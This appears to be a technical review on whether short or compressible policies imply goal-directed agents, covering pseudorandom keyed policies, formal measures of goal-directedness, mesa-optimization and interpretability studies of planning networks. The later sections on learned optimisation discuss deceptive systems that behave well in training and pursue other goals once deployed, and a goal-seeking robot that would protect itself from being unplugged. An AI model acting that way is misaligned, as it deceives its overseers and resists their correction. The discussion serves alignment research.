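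The security proof changes the tree one level at a time, replacing labels that G produced with truly random ones. An observer who asks about q histories sees at most q labels on any level. If no test of G beats guessing by more than ε, each replacement changes the observer's chance of noticing by at most qε. For k-bit inputs, the total change is at most kqε, the bound that *The Goldreich-Goldwasser-Micali Construction* states. With ε = 2^−120 and about a trillion histories (q = 2^40), this is about 2.5 × 10^−22.

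All of this assumes a suitable G exists. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions both exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and doing so would also prove that P ≠ NP.

### What an observer without the key can learn

Three hundred recorded actions almost certainly give the observer enough data to determine the key, and with it the whole policy. A wrong key matches all 300 with probability of about 2^−300, so among 2^256 keys the expected number of wrong ones that match is about 2^−44.

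Finding the key by trying every candidate takes about 2^257 evaluations, or 7 × 10^84 steps, since most wrong keys fail after an action or two. At 10^18 steps per second, that is about 2 × 10^59 years. The step count is far below Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations for the universe, but a 512-bit key would raise it above that limit. Key recovery is also a function-inversion problem, so Hellman's chains apply, but preparing the tables would take about as long as trying every key.

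Bogdanov and Rosen show why an observer can't predict the agent without the key either. Suppose an efficient learner studies a set of histories and actions, then predicts the action for a new history correctly 60% of the time. On a truly random table, it would be right 50% of the time. Checking its predictions would therefore distinguish the policy from a random table, which the definition rules out.

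A guess about the agent's goal is also a predictor when combined with a fast planner that works out what an agent with that goal would do. For a fixed planner, there are fewer than 2^81 goals of up to 80 bits, or about ten characters of text. Testing one goal on 2^17 random histories would expose any key for which it predicts 60% of the actions, so with ε = 2^−120 the share of such keys is at most about 301 × 2^17 × 2^−120, or 2^−95. Over all the goals, these shares add up to less than one key in 10,000, so for the remaining keys no goal of this length predicts 60% of the actions. Excluding longer goals this way requires a longer key, because a goal of more than 256 bits has room for the key itself.

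Somebody who opens the device and reads the key can predict every action by running the function, without referring to any goal.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

K^t assigns this policy a low value even though its behaviour looks random to every observer who could exist in practice. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a pair of measures that take the observer's limits into account. Let X be random data, such as the actions of an agent whose key the observer doesn't know. A model P is a program that, within T steps, can calculate the probability of any possible data set and can also draw samples. The best model P* is the one that minimises

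|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The two parts of the minimum are the measures:

- the epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|, which is the structure an observer with time T can use, and
- the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], which is what remains unpredictable.

For n bits from a pseudorandom generator, with T polynomial, Finzi and colleagues prove that

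n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. So the data have almost as much entropy as n coin tosses and almost no structure. The result applies to the keyed policy because its actions on a fixed list of histories are themselves the output of a pseudorandom generator, with the key as the seed.

The proof uses any good model as a test to distinguish pseudorandom strings from truly random ones. Since probabilities add up to 1, a model can assign a probability of 2^−(n−t) or more, which saves at least t bits, to at most 2^(n−t) strings. A truly random n-bit string is one of these with probability at most 2^−t. For a pseudorandom string, that probability can be at most ε higher, because otherwise the model would distinguish the two. Large savings are therefore rare, and summing over all t gives an average saving of at most a bit or two, plus nε.

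For the actions on the first million histories, in order, the measures compare as follows.

| Policy | Shortest fast program | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | very short | about 0 | small constant |
| Table filled by coin tosses | about 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | small constant |
| Keyed function, unknown key | at most about 10,300 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | small constant |

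The values depend on T. A model with time to try all 2^256 keys could average over them, which would reduce the entropy of the keyed policy's actions to about 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues see a similar dependence in chess. An observer with enormous computing power can use minimax, a simple model, while one with moderate power needs something like AlphaZero's network of millions of parameters. But a learner can acquire chess skill gradually, whereas partial progress towards a key gives no useful predictions.

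These definitions limit the time for running a model but not the time for finding it. If we fix one key and measure the actions of that single agent, the best model contains the key. It takes about 10,300 bits and predicts all million actions, so the entropy falls to zero and the key counts as structure, although no efficient observer could discover it. The key therefore has to be random in the definition to represent an observer's ignorance of it. In another theorem, Finzi and colleagues consider fixed keys and prove, by counting short models, that for some keys the best model is longer than log₂ m bits, where m is the length of the key. They acknowledge that this is a very modest amount of structure.

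### How hard it is to recognise a short description

The keyed policy is one example of a short description that nobody can find. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, link such examples to the difficulty of measuring compressibility. They prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average" to compute, for any polynomial t(n) somewhat larger than n. "Mildly hard on average" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings. If p(n) were n², every such algorithm would fail on at least one in a million 1,000-bit strings.

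Suppose first that there are no one-way functions. Consider the function that takes a length ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t steps, and returns ℓ and the output. Inverting it means finding an ℓ-bit program for a given string, so we can find the string's K^t by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until one works. Every string has a program that contains it, so ordinary strings appear among the outputs often enough that inverting the function for nearly all outputs also means inverting it for nearly all strings. K^t would then be easy to compute on average.

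If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. Their outputs have short, fast programs and most random strings do not, so an algorithm that computed K^t would tell the two apart. But a generator that turns 256 bits into 1,000 can output at most one in 2^744 of all 1,000-bit strings, so an algorithm could be wrong about every output and still be right about almost all strings. Liu and Pass therefore construct a generator that adds only a logarithmic number of bits to its seed, so that its outputs make up a sizeable share of all strings.

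Monroe restates the theorem in terms of information, saying that efficient procedures cannot reliably recover the length of the shortest fast description from the string alone. Goldberg and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that the main question is now whether anyone can recognise or find short descriptions efficiently, rather than whether they exist. Recognising and finding them are different tasks in principle, since one could detect that a string is compressible without being able to compress it. In many settings, however, a procedure that separates structured objects from random ones is enough to build a learning algorithm, so an observer who could reliably detect hidden structure could often learn it too.

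*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) finds a similar gap for infinite sequences. If one-way functions exist, how much fast programs can compress a sequence does not determine how well an efficient gambler can do by betting on its next bits.

Therefore, if one-way functions exist, a short policy can lack visible regularity. If they don't, observers could detect the regularity in the keyed policy, and refuting the claim that compressible policies look goal-directed would require simpler counterexamples.

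### Two simple robots

Shah's twitching robot follows a short, fast policy with no visible goal. Its motors are connected to a random number generator, so it twitches unpredictably until it breaks. A few lines of code describe its behaviour completely: toss a coin, then move left or right. No device can hold a table of 10^90 random actions, but a robot can act at random without one if it doesn't have to repeat its response to the same history. With the keyed policy, it can also repeat its responses, if they only need to look random.

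The policy that always takes the same action is even simpler. It is short and fast on every measure, its security does not depend on any conjecture, and it is easy to predict, but it pursues no goal. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would protect its motors and power supply, while one that just twitches would let somebody unplug it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* draws the same distinction and also describes only the robot that wants to twitch as dangerous.

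A utility function over twitches doesn't necessarily produce the dangerous robot either. Suppose a twitch at step t is worth 3^−t. All the later twitches together are worth at most half as much as the current one, so the robot never gives up a twitch now to secure more later. As long as it can twitch at every step, it behaves exactly like the robot with no goal.

These policies are common among short programs. If we draw a program at random, giving each l-bit program a weight of 2^−l, a 50-bit constant policy is 2^15,950 times as likely as a 16,000-bit chess program. Selecting only for shortness therefore mostly yields policies that do very little.

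### "Do what the keyed function says"

One might reply that all three policies have a short goal. The keyed agent wants to obey F_s, and the constant one wants to perform its one action. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, takes this possibility seriously. She imagines that the twitching agent has refined preferences over whole histories, and nothing in its behaviour could disprove this.

Such a goal, like Shah's utility function, only restates the policy and predicts nothing further. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* compares such constructions to overfitting a curve. Its robot shoots a laser at anything that looks blue, and calling it a minimiser of blueness suggests plans that its program does not contain. In chess, by contrast, a 100-byte test for checkmate, combined with the rules and a planner, predicts good moves in positions nobody has seen before. If the rules change, the same goal predicts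 different moves, whereas the keyed agent would act exactly as before if its actions began to have different effects.

If trivial goals counted, every short policy would be goal-directed, and the claim would be true but useless, because it would give no reason to expect an agent to plan ahead or protect itself. AI Impacts makes the related point that the dispute is about what agents will physically do, not just about the word "goal-directed".

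### Selection for performance

A better reply is that nobody would keep such an agent. In a task with 300 steps, where one of two actions is right at each step and any mistake is fatal, the keyed policy succeeds with probability 2^−300. Training or competition would remove it almost immediately, along with the twitching robot. The constant policy would survive only if the same action were right every time. The Dovetail theorem on robust policies likewise has a performance requirement, since it applies only to policies that outperform every constant one.

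This reply seems right for most tasks that people want agents to do, but there are exceptions. Bogdanov and Rosen describe how two people who share a key can authenticate messages: the sender attaches F_s(m) to each message m, and the receiver recomputes it. A buyer who selected such devices for good performance would get outputs with no visible pattern, because any pattern would help a forger. In matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match, an unpredictable player is the hardest to exploit. These devices serve somebody's purpose, but an observer who sees only their outputs cannot tell what it is.

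Selection also acts only on the histories that occur. If training covers 10^12 of the 4 × 10^90 possible histories, a policy that is competent on those and pseudorandom on all the others gets a perfect score. A preference for short programs does help the argument here, because the mixed policy needs code for both types of behaviour and for choosing between them. A policy that continues to behave as it did in training will often be shorter. But shortness favours competence here only because selection for performance has already excluded the constant policy.

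One can show in general that a bound on complexity cannot replace the performance requirement, by scrambling any competent agent's choices with a keyed function. For the 2024 chess network, we can number the legal moves in each position and shift the network's choice by a pseudorandom amount computed from the position, wrapping around from the last move to the first. A position fits in 300 bits, so the change adds about 10,000 bits to the network's 4.3 billion (less than 0.001%) and about 3 × 10^7 steps to its running time of 4.3 × 10^11 (less than 0.01%).

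The scrambled network chooses moves that no efficient observer without the key can distinguish from random ones, and it plays chess about as well as a random player. Any limit on K, K^t, Kt, KT or circuit size that allows the original network with a little room to spare also allows the scrambled one. Excluding it requires a premise about how well the agent performs and in which environments.

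## Goal-directedness when computation has a price

A limit on length or running time does not exclude the scrambled chess network, so an account of goals must also refer to the agent's environments. In *Goals and short descriptions*, Campolo proposes examining one agent design in environments of growing size. If a single short procedure for assigning rewards accounts for the agent's policies in all of them, that procedure is the agent's goal.

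Campolo's example is a maze in which every square except the exit has a small negative reward, so the best policy is to take the quickest way out. The procedure only has to recognise the exit, and it works unchanged in a larger maze. A reward function with a different, patternless value on every square also produces a policy, but its description grows with the maze, as a lookup table does. Campolo adds that two agents can pursue the same goal with different intensity. An agent that picks at random from the best few per cent of its options has nearly the same description as one that always takes the best.

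The proposal counts only description length, so it misses a large difference in running time between mazes and chess. In a maze of a million squares, a program can find the shortest way out by visiting each square at most once, which takes a few million steps. In chess, every known method of perfect play soon takes impossibly long as the board grows, so every real player on a large board departs from the policy that the short description specifies. If we also count running time, a goal must have a short description and take little enough computation to pursue that the agent's behaviour still resembles pursuit of that goal.

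A policy that always performs the same action is a problem for Campolo in either case, because "perform that action" describes it in every environment. Someone in the discussion suggested excluding goals that concern only the agent's own output. Campolo thought this distinction useful, though it does not follow from the idea of short descriptions.

### Five resources and a price for each

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, asked whether one can tell from a policy alone that it pursues a goal. Being optimal for some utility function and some beliefs about the environment is not enough, because the utility function could be one like Shah's, or the agent could believe that any other behaviour leads to disaster. Kosoy therefore wanted the policy to be much more complex than the goal and the beliefs together, so that mentioning the goal would make the policy's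 description much shorter.

With plain K this seemed impossible, because the optimal policy for a goal and an environment is never much longer than the two descriptions combined. Kosoy's remedy was to count computation too. A program P runs before deployment and prints a circuit R, which the agent then uses at every step to turn an observation and its memory into an action and a new memory. The cost of the policy is

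C = length(P) + a · log₂ size(R) + b · space(R) + c · log₂ time(P) + d · space(P),

where space(R) is the circuit's depth or the number of bits of memory, whichever is larger, and a, b, c and d are prices. The logarithms make a brute-force search over n bits about as expensive as storing n bits.

Now let U be a utility function, ζ the agent's beliefs, and D the number of bits by which ζ departs from a default prior that favours cheap environments. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some U and ζ, every policy π′ that earns at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

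C(π′) ≥ D + C(U) + g.

So achieving the goal as well as π does must cost at least g bits more than stating the goal and the beliefs.

Suppose an agent sees 60 random bits y and must find the x for which f(x) = y. The function f gives every x a different output, its code takes 1,000 bits, and a circuit for it has 2^20 gates. Each doubling of the circuit's size counts as one bit, and the other three resources are not counted.

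| | Length in bits | log₂ of gates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: 1 if f(x) = y, otherwise 0 | 1,050 | 20 | 1,070 |
| Beliefs: y consists of coin tosses | – | – | 50 |
| Policy: try every x | 1,100 | 80 | 1,180 |

If no policy with a lower bit total does as well, g is 1,180 − 1,070 − 50 = 60, exactly the size of the search. Stored chains could shrink the circuit to roughly 2^50 gates and save 30 bits, but the code for building them would almost certainly take more than that. If only length counts, the same calculation gives 1,100 − 1,050 − 50 = 0.

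A commenter objected that wrapping a policy in a reward function like Shah's adds only a few bits, so a policy's complexity would never be much greater than its goal's. Kosoy answered that this is true for the wrapped reward function but not for all others. If the wrapper takes 10 bits here, the wrapped goal has a complexity of 1,190, and g for that goal is at most −10. For the goal of inverting f, g is 60, so that goal explains the policy better. The definition works whenever achieving a goal is much harder than checking whether it has been achieved.

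Kosoy later corrected the claim that plain K makes the idea empty. The bound on optimal policies assumes that a program can compute the agent's beliefs. But the default prior in the unbounded version is AIXI's mixture of all computable environments, which no program can compute. An agent that adopts this prior has D = 0, but its optimal policy may be uncomputable. If so, no program does as well, g is infinite, and Kosoy calls the policy perfectly goal-directed. Switching to another universal machine changes the unbounded g by only a constant.

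The unbounded version is less informative about agents that someone could build. A policy does as well as itself, so g cannot exceed C(π) − D − C(U). When C is plain K, g is therefore at most about S for an agent with S stored bits, however long it computes.

The version with prices counts computation, but its logarithms cause the same trouble as in Kt. With a = 1, exhaustive minimax has a total price of about 16,400 and plays chess at least as well as anyone. It is therefore among the policies π′ for every chess player, which keeps g below 16,400 for all of them. Raising the price of time can prevent this, but the price has to be very high. If we count the weights of the 2024 search-free network as description, the network's total is lower than minimax's only when each doubling of computation adds about 12 million bits. Kosoy leaves the prices open, so somebody has to choose them before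 applying the definition.

### Time limits and the wrong goals

Kosoy also conjectured that a policy with a high enough g has essentially one goal, meaning that if several goals fit the policy, pursuing any one of them would serve the others almost as well. Kosoy came to think the formal statement was false but hoped another version would hold. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives reasons to doubt that simplicity can identify goals at all when the agent may be irrational.

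They represent an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the agent's biases. An observer who knows the whole policy π looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Some pairs fit any policy:

- a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that greedily takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
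- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

Each degenerate pair needs little more than a description of π, which any pair that fits must contain implicitly, so the degenerate pairs are always close to the shortest. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible pair also gives a pair with the same policy and about the same length. For example, a strong chess player who wants to win has the same policy as one who wants to lose but is consistently bad at it.

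Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs stay close to the minimum under both Kt and KT, so penalizing running time would not rule them out. The greedy planner is the harder case because it has to run π once for each available action to find the rewarded one. With 30 legal moves, this multiplies the running time by 30, which is a large increase in KT but adds only about five bits to Kt. In an appendix, they remove this difference by letting the planner read the code of the reward function. If the code has the form "run π and compare", the planner runs π once and returns its action. The pair with zero reward needs no such change, since it takes no longer than π.

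Limiting only the reward or only the planner also fails, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but a combination that uses one of them in half of all states and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

None of the degenerate pairs gets a positive g in Kosoy's definition. With zero reward, doing nothing is as good as π and much simpler. The reward for obeying π is as complex as π itself. With the negative reward, π does as badly as possible, so any simple policy does at least as well. The results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Armstrong and Mindermann minimise the total length of an explanation, whereas Kosoy looks for a goal that is much simpler than any policy that achieves it. Kosoy also assumes that the agent is good at maximising, which rules out the reversed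 chess player. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer needs some assumption of this kind, since the observer cannot infer it from behaviour. But under Kosoy's assumption, an agent with severe biases gets a low g whatever it wants, if a simpler policy would achieve its goal better.

The agent's internal workings may help identify its goal when its behaviour doesn't. In another appendix, Alice holds a strong poker hand and decides to call. She may want money and have judged her cards good enough, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites, but either would explain the call. We could tell which one she has from the procedure she uses to decide, provided we know what the quantities in it stand for.

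### What length and time penalties select

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. Training is a search over networks, and Hubinger and colleagues ask when it will produce a network that does its own search.

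Pressure for short policies should favour goal-directedness. The directions through one long maze take many bits, but a program that solves any maze is short. Training with a strong bias towards short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it uses only one maze.

Diversity should work in the same direction. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, one for each halving of the set of candidate policies. Suppose training can supply P bits in total for N kinds of situation that need entirely different behaviour. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up h(x) of them, and the rest goes into habits for the N situations. Training then does best with the x that maximises

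(P − h(x))/N + x.

Take P = 1,000,000 and h(x) = 100x². For N = 1,000, the best network gets 997.5 bits per situation from habits and 5 from search. For N = 10,000, it gets 75 from habits and 50 from search. For N = 100,000, it uses its whole budget for a search worth 100 bits, since habits alone would provide only 10.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and commenters raised several objections to it on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of that part of the paper. One disputed the assumption that h does not depend on N, which treats search as the same algorithm everywhere. That might be true of something like AIXI, but a practical search has to include knowledge of its domain. Satisfiability, for example, is hard in general but easy when each condition involves at most two variables. Hubinger agreed that h varies and defended the assumption as an approximation.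 Another commenter pointed out that one policy can serve many tasks, as when a language model predicts text of every kind, whereas in the toy model every situation needs its own policy.

A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect to a penalty on program length, because it favours optimising during training and storing the results as habits. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest circuit for a task never contains a search.

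They also argue that a time penalty makes search less likely but may make the goals of any remaining search less accurate. A network that does search can save time by pursuing a proxy, a goal that is quick to evaluate and usually goes together with the one used in training. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but a child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts. A child who cared only about descendants would have to work out that an injured toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. A preference for short descriptions can also favour proxies, because there are many possible proxies and some will be shorter to describe than the intended goal.

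Shah doubted that good performance needs learned search and argued that a large enough collection of heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. A commenter proposed a game as a counterexample. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each move the string is replaced by its SHA-256 hash, a standard scrambling function. After ten moves, the first bit decides who wins. This version is too small to prove much, because a 341-bit table covers all 341 positions the first player can face. But the commenter also described a one-player version that starts from a random string. If the string has 256 bits, no table could cover every start, whereas searching all sequences of ten moves needs only 2,046 hashes. Shah replied that such tasks are not realistic, but admitted to having no definition of "realistic".

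### Can the smallest circuit contain a search?

The conjecture about small circuits matters because of the fear of deception, in which a system behaves well during training only to be deployed and pursue something else. Such a system has to spend time checking whether it is still in training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had therefore asked whether the fastest solution to a task is always free of deception.

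In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit that performs a task can be deceptive. Suppose that, for some set of tasks, the smallest adequate circuit searches for a policy that fits the data it receives and then runs that policy. Suppose also that the policy it finds for one of these tasks is deceptive. We can combine the tasks into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random. The same circuit is the smallest one for the combined task, so it sometimes behaves deceptively. The fastest search does not necessarily find the fastest policy, so a penalty on the circuit's size does not extend to the policy it finds.

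A commenter noted that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit has that property. Hubinger agreed that the proof is this general, and said he included the story about learning to make the assumptions plausible.

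Another critic questioned the assumptions. People use machine learning because they cannot write down good policies directly, but the smallest circuit need not be one that anyone could find, so it might contain the finished policies and skip the learning. Hubinger answered that a table of policies grows with every task while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough tasks the learning algorithm must be smaller. For finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, for instance, something like step-by-step descent seems hard to beat. The critic agreed about tables but still expected a collection of good heuristics to be smaller than a general search.

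Function inversion gives some support to both. Finding the shortest fast program that fits some data is a form of learning, and Hirahara, Ilango and Williams built circuits for it that combine search with stored results. These circuits are far smaller than one that tries every program. If this is typical, the smallest circuit for a hard and varied task combines search with habits.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

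In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned the game on 8 × 8 boards over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no simulator or search procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

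Bush and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to predict, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than others given only the board. Together, their outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a first attempt was blocked. When the agent was made to wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate with each additional pass through the layers.

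To test whether the routes affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution and altered the activations to represent the long one. At the third layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, at least in Sokoban. They acknowledge that it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

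Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type, trained on 10 × 10 boards. They identified 59 of its 96 internal maps of the board as plans, each recording where a box or the agent will move in a certain direction. Preventing these maps from carrying information from one step to the next lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 maps. Fixed weights extend each route one square at a time. When a route is blocked, negative values at the obstacle travel back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it.

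The algorithm is recognisably a search, but it includes habits. The weights that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so the network turns mainly when it can't go straight on. The search is also shallow for a planner, and extra time adds little. Showing the network the opening position ten times before its first move raises its solve rate by 4.7%. Sokoban with boards of any size is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so if PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, no network whose size and running time grow only polynomially with board size can solve every level.

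### Language models that plan a word ahead

The evidence for language models is weaker. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a line's final rhyme before writing the line and used it to shape the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count something as planning only if the model represents a later word and that representation causes the model both to produce the word and to write earlier words that lead up to it.

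In the simplest test, models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" follows. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was right. Switching off the internal features for the later word made correct choices of "an" less likely, and amplifying those features in models that had failed made correct choices more likely. Given 985 opening lines of couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the planned rhyme shaped the rest of the line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly reports that in most of the open models it tests, including Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, information about the coming rhyme is present at the line break, but the models do not use it from there.

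Reasoning in writing gives a model more time to search before each action. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the moves that language models consider in written reasoning about four-in-a-row, and finds that the models looked less far ahead than human players. Looking further ahead did not explain any more of their success once the number of alternatives considered was taken into account. Deleting parts of the reasoning showed that the choice of move depended mostly on the parts that looked only a few moves ahead. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model trained on noughts and crosses described a board with one O and six empty squares as having two Os and one empty square, but still chose an optimal move, so the written plan can't have been the source of that move.

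All these models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size. Depth also matters. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a k-layer transformer that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph, or 129 steps with ten layers, and proves that training on suitable worked examples can produce it. A fixed number of layers still limits how far such a network can look ahead before each output.

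### Search and habit in one policy

The shortest known policies for hard tasks are the most search-like and the slowest. A device that has to act by a deadline must replace part of the search with stored results, which makes its policy longer and ties it to the situations covered in training. Penalizing running time therefore weakens the inference from "compressible" to "goal-directed", because the penalty often excludes the policies that best fit the description "pursues this goal".

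One example of the remaining mixture is a chess network from Leela Chess Zero, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* as it chose moves in a single pass. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025). Earlier work had found that, in puzzles it solves, the network represents moves two steps ahead and uses them to choose its move. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move the network would make if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle or late layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong.

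The network also looked ahead in these positions. Its activations contained future moves from the correct continuation, and these still influenced its choice. But 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Its estimate of who would win favoured the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counter the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The preference presumably helps in most games, but in these positions it overrides a search that has already found the correct move.

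Predicting this network's moves by assuming a competent planner that aims to win works well in general but fails in these puzzles. A better prediction has to include the habit, which makes the description longer. Campolo had proposed an intermediate design, with a compressed goal plus explicit behaviour for special cases, to make agents safer. Leela acquired its version through training. Shah likewise expected learned systems to have broad abilities without dividing neatly into an objective and the means of pursuing it. How well a goal predicts such a system's behaviour depends on how often its habits and its search lead to different actions, and that can change when the system meets situations unlike those in training.
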